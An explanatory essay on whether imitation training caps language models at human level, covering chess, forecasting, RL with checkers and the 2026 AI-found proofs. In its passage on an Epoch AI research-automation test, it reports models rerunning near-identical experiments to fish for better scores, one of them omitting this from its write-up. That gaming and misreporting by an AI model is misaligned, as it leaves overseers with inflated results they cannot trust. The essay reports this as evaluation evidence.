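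The newest systems also search the news, combine several models and in some cases receive further training. Their results therefore provide little evidence about imitation alone. They also can't test the text-inference ceiling, because each system reads new information before it answers.

### Chess from written moves

Chess ratings put models and people on the same scale without relying on human labels. Zhang and colleagues' models passed the best-writer ceiling when the writers were players rated up to 1000 or 1300, and the 2026 model CHSM8 reached a rating of 1837. Under the standard rating formula, a player with that rating would score less than half a point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2800, although online and official ratings aren't strictly comparable.

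This distance from the top is weak evidence about a ceiling on text in general, because these small networks don't look ahead. Chess programs have matched the best humans since 1997 by searching through possible moves, not by copying people. The pooled-knowledge ceiling is also untested, because weak players often find the same good moves.

### Dwarkesh Patel's question

Exams test whether a model can answer the questions it is given. Patel asked why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not put it together unprompted. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes him telling a scientist that models "haven't been able to make a single new connection" leading to a discovery. He said a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

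This is a challenge about the pooled-knowledge ceiling. The missing discoveries are ones like Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

The economist Tyler Cowen answered in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel said he had heard no good answers.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a longer reply in *LLM Daydreaming*. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so the model can't build on what it worked out in earlier conversations. It also does nothing between requests, whereas people have ideas in the shower about problems they had put aside. Gwern proposes a program that repeatedly draws two facts at random, has a model look for a connection between them, has another model judge the result, and stores the few good connections for later use.

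The difficulty is the number of combinations. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and a program that checked a thousand pairs a second would need almost 16 years to get through them. Nearly all the pairs would be worthless. Gwern guesses that such a search might make an answer up to 20 times as expensive, a price few users would pay for an occasional insight.

Other replies blame a lack of contact with the world. Sean Goedecke considers whether models need to run physical experiments, but notes that this wouldn't explain the lack of new mathematics. Goedecke suggests that nobody may yet have built the right software around the models, as developers had for programming. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf's explanation is that models do "manifold filling", which means they fill the gaps between known facts without questioning those facts. That is an odd explanation for the absence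 of discoveries like Swanson's, which filled such a gap.

Gwern's reply fits the evidence best. Models were poor at joining facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, and hardly anyone was paying to run them on random pairs of facts. Either would lead to few discoveries, even if a model could recognise a good connection when shown one. The comparison with a person is also hard to test, since nobody has memorised the scientific literature. The lack of discoveries was therefore evidence about what models did by default, and much weaker evidence of a limit on what they had learned.

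The question had changed by June 2026, when Patel interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, about new proofs found by AI. They discussed whether finding proofs amounts to general intelligence and whether AI can find undiscovered connections between fields. Patel and the mathematician Terence Tao discussed selection bias in reports of AI discoveries. If researchers announce only their successes, a model that rarely finds anything can look like one that often does.

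Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but wrote that this doubt was clearly no longer justified once models were solving important open problems in mathematics.

### GPT-4.5 and smaller gains

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a large test of what more pretraining could add. Many users found it a modest improvement for its price, and some critics took this as a sign that imitation was nearing its limit.

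GPT-4.5's forecasting score was 0.03 better than GPT-4's and 0.02 worse than the superforecasters', but part of it came from copying market prices. On questions where the prompt included a market price, Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to them. The comparison with superforecasters is also indirect, because they and GPT-4.5 never answered the same questions.

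Suppose, though, that the gains from pretraining really had become smaller. That is what the usual formula for a model's prediction loss implies, with or without a ceiling. OpenAI used the version

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation in training, a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models, and b is negative. With models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code.

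If b = −0.05 and a model's loss is 1.00 above the floor c, ten times the computation reduces that gap to 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79 and a thousand times to 0.71. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by a little less than the one before. The formula has no term for human ability, so this pattern is the same whether the model writes worse or better than people do.

A shortage of text would also slow progress. On the Limitless Podcast in 2025, Patel repeated Ilya Sutskever's description of internet text as the fossil fuel of AI, a supply built up over decades of writing. If a developer has already used most of the good text, a bigger network has less new material to learn from. More text from equally able writers would help in that case, but not if the writers' ability were the limit.

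Tests can also understate progress. A model that rises from 86.4% to 93.2% on MMLU has halved its errors but gained only 6.8 points. The next halving would add 3.4, and wrong answers in the key would eventually stop the score from rising. On a harder test, the same models' scores might be far apart.

If there is an imitation ceiling, progress should stop at a level that depends on the writers' ability. To test this, researchers would train the same network on equal amounts of text from weaker and stronger writers and see whether progress stopped at different levels. The chess experiments with rating limits come close to this design. GPT-4.5 was a bigger model, but its developers didn't vary the writers' ability, so its results can't distinguish an imitation ceiling from limited data, rising cost or tests that had become too easy.

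### The results against the four ceilings

| Result | Average writer | Best writer | Pooled knowledge | Text inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on human exams | Passed in many subjects, if test-takers stand in for writers | Not tested | No room to pass it, since the examiners knew the answers | Not tested |
| GPT-4 on 57 subjects (MMLU) | Probably passed | Probably passed, because nobody is expert in all 57 | Not reached | Not tested |
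| GPT-4 on the plastic surgery exam | Passed for trainees | Not tested | Not reached | Not tested |
| Models on BrainBench | Passed for neuroscientists | Unclear, with about six answers per person | Some evidence against it | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 on forecasting | Passed for the general public | Not passed | Not tested, because it copied market prices | Not tested |
| Forecasting systems of 2026 | Passed | Roughly level with top forecasters | No clear win over market prices | Doesn't apply, because they read new information |
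| Chess models trained on weak players | Passed | Passed for rating limits of 1000 and 1300 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Few discoveries before 2026 | No bearing | No bearing | Consistent with a ceiling, but also with nobody asking | Weak evidence at most |
| Smaller gains from more pretraining | Can't separate a ceiling from other causes | Same | Same | Same |

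## Do discoveries by models trained on checked results break any of these ceilings?

In 2026, language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their developers had probably trained them on checked results as well as human text, so the proofs are evidence about the two kinds of training combined, not about imitation alone.

### How checking changes the target

In pretraining, the correct next word is whatever the writer wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0, often by comparing the final answer with a known one. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

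Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the quantity that training tries to raise as

J = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} [r(x, y)]

where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, and r is the checker's mark. This is the expected mark from the average-writer argument, with one change. There the writers fixed the distribution of answers, while here training changes the distribution to raise the mark.

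In the earlier example, 20% of writers answer the question correctly, 30% share one mistake, and the rest give various other answers. Imitation training stops changing the model once its answers match those proportions. Training with a checker keeps changing it. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer, the change in answer y's score is proportional to π(y)(r(y) − J), where π(y) is the model's probability of giving y, r(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if not, and J is the average reward. Here J is 0.2, so the change is proportional to 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16 for the right answer and 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06 for the shared mistake. With continued training, the right answer can become more common than the mistake, which no temperature setting can achieve.

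The model has to succeed sometimes to learn this way. A common method, GRPO, takes a group of attempts at one problem, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

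The checker can still rely on human knowledge, since many training problems in mathematics come with an answer that somebody worked out. But the model can use a different method from that person's, and a proof checker doesn't need an answer in advance.

### Proofs that nobody had

Paul Erdős conjectured about 80 years ago that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. In May 2026 an unreleased model from OpenAI disproved this with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for infinitely many n and some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called the model's proof the first by AI that would probably have reached mathematics' top journal if people had produced it alone. Mathematicians have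 since built on the proof, in one case to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

Another result concerns ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two n × n grids of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

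OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and a proof in November that no lower exponent is. If n is 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, an exponent of 2.371 means about 3 billion operations, 2.25 means 1 billion, and 2 would have meant 100 million. The November proof works by contradiction, showing that an algorithm with a lower exponent could repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until they use fewer resources than another theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Several mathematicians have re-proved or extended the October proof, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it and gives an explicit algorithm.

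A model that gave the answer experts would have given might well have said 2. The proof exceeds the pooled-knowledge ceiling because specialists had already been reading one another's work on this problem for more than fifty years. In the three-writer exam, by contrast, a committee of the writers might have matched a model that combined their facts. The proof also bears on the suggestion that models can't form new concepts, because it introduces "sphere tensors" and a "price" for tensors that behaves like a distance. These definitions are new, though mathematicians might reasonably disagree about whether they are new in the sense that the concept of force once was.

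None of this exceeds the text-inference ceiling, since a perfect reader of the axioms would already know every theorem that follows from them.

The proofs weren't a few lucky finds, either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, covers problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The tokens used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for a smaller model. One of the results was a theorem about quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student.

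In October OpenAI released 722 more papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups and that the model was given about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted along with the successes, which partly answers Patel and Tao's worry about selection bias. OpenAI later withdrew three papers over a sign error, none of which had a formal proof.

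### What OpenAI has disclosed about training

OpenAI has said much more about how it ran these models than about how it trained them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October papers, mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. Neither this announcement nor the August one describes the training data or the amount of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it would be surprising if the company had since abandoned it. But how much each stage of training contributed isn't public.

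The training data came into dispute in September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in an article also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, and says he got no answer. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), the company said it couldn't rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models, though no evidence shows that the drafts contributed to the proof.

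If a model learns from unpublished drafts, its results can look newer than they are. This makes it hard to know whether to credit the model with any single proof. But unpublished drafts are a much weaker explanation for hundreds of results in many fields, some of which overturned what specialists believed.

These discoveries disprove the claim that no system built on a language model can go beyond existing human knowledge. Silver and Sutton's claim about imitation alone is still open, because imitation was probably only part of the models' training.

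### Did the base models already have the ability?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate is

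pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

The researchers used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reinforcement-trained versions were clearly better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The trend also appeared within a single training run, in which the model was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested on 821 others.

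| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

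Guessing is a concern with this many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that seemed easiest to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the seven problems the base model had solved this rarely, five had at least one valid solution, one had none, and one was ambiguous. The programming results are safer, since code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

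Some of the paper's results are less one-sided than its summary, which says that base models consistently win when k is large. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three produced models that solved more of the new problems in 256 attempts than the base model did, with the best reaching 69.7%. On an easier test, all six beat it. These leads are tiny, and "about equal" seems a fairer description of the short training runs. The decline over 450 steps is stronger evidence for the summary's claim.

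The researchers also tested an existing small model that had learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The small model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitating a stronger teacher had therefore extended what the model could do, which practising against a checker had failed to do. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its skill came from that training or from its larger base model.

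### Longer training and longer problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Two later works suggest that it can. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of a model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues in its title and attributes the improvement to curriculum training, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones.

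A simple example shows how a curriculum could help. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of eight attempts contains a success to learn from less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that practice on two-step problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%. The model then solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time, and nearly every group of eight contains a success.

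The same arithmetic makes it hard to distinguish greater reliability from new ability. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time needs about a billion attempts on average to solve a 30-step problem, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time needs about 24. Training that brings about this change could be described as making the model more reliable at steps it could already do, or as letting it solve a problem that the base model can't. Contest problems are short enough for a base model to catch up in a few hundred attempts, but a 111-page proof like the one for ω may not be.

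### What this implies about pretraining

If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the largest models, reinforcement learning only made the models more likely to produce proofs that the base models could already have produced in a realistic number of attempts. In that case, imitation had already taken the models past everything their writers knew, so the pooled-knowledge ceiling on pretraining is false.

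If reinforcement learning created the ability instead, the proofs don't break that ceiling. A skeptic can use Yue and colleagues' result to argue that reinforcement learning adds nothing, or can argue that imitation stops at human knowledge, but the proofs of 2026 make it very hard to argue both. A skeptic who did would have to credit the proofs to something else, such as the large amount of computation the models use when they run.

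The phrase "a realistic number of attempts" is essential because a correct solution found by chance doesn't show that a program knows mathematics. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries.

I think pretraining probably supplies most of the individual steps, and reinforcement learning makes long chains of them possible. The evidence from small models can't establish how much each contributes in large ones.

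### Research without a reliable checker

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check a proof. But much of research is deciding what is worth trying, and no program can check that decision at the time.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*. Models chose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

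With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in most runs, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The labels are also human opinions, so the test can show that models fall short of experts but not that they surpass them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that measured results instead of opinions. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of post-training a language model. The target was a recent human method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

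Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when adjusted for time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation gave a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up.

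Models may stay near or below human level wherever no checker exists. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, lends this some support by saying that progress gets held up where models have worse judgment or can't check themselves well enough. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, even in projects where AI proposes and tests its own ideas.

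The other reading is that these gaps are temporary. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have. In the same discussion as Schulman, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation beyond its training tasks. Millidge thinks a permanent gap between benchmarks and the real world is unlikely.

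The Epoch AI test is weaker evidence for the first reading than it seems. The models did have a checker, because they could measure how well each new method worked. Their problem was that the measurements were slow, expensive and noisy. Newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still failed to match its results, so carrying out the idea was difficult even for models that already knew it. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because it is a published success that most human teams given the same task would presumably not have invented either.

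In both tests, models scored well below the best people. If there were a ceiling at human level, scores would rise to that level and stop. These scores are still too low to show whether that happens.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A developer could take a base model as large as the models that produced the 2026 proofs and give it problems that were still unsolved at its training cutoff. The model would make perhaps a thousand attempts at each problem. A proof checker would pick out any correct attempts, but the model would not be trained on them. The developer would then give the same problems to the same base model after reinforcement learning, with the same computing budget.

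A third version should learn only from human-written proofs, without feedback from a checker. Base models sometimes fail because they drift into another kind of document, and this training would teach the model to keep to a long argument. Including finished proofs as examples in the base model's prompt would help in the same way.

Keeping the training text clean would be harder. The web now contains much writing by models trained with reinforcement learning, and a base model that imitates it doesn't imitate only people. A developer would have to filter out this text, along with users' private drafts. A base model from 2022 would avoid most of the problem but might be too weak to prove anything new.

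The problems could come from a project like First Proof, a challenge of ten research questions. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* notes that mathematicians had solved these questions but never published the answers. They would therefore show whether a model can solve a problem without a published solution. Testing the pooled-knowledge ceiling would also require problems that no one had solved. The rules should be fixed beforehand too, because OpenAI acknowledged that in its First Proof attempt, people chose the best of several answers to some problems.

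At the August prices, a thousand attempts at each of ten problems would cost about $2 million, which a large developer could afford. If the base model succeeded even once on a problem that nobody had solved, imitation alone would have passed the pooled-knowledge ceiling. A thousand failures would prove less, because they would rule out only success rates above about 0.3%. If the reinforcement-trained version then solved the same problem in a few attempts, most of the practical credit would belong to the checker, even if the base model might have solved it in a million more.
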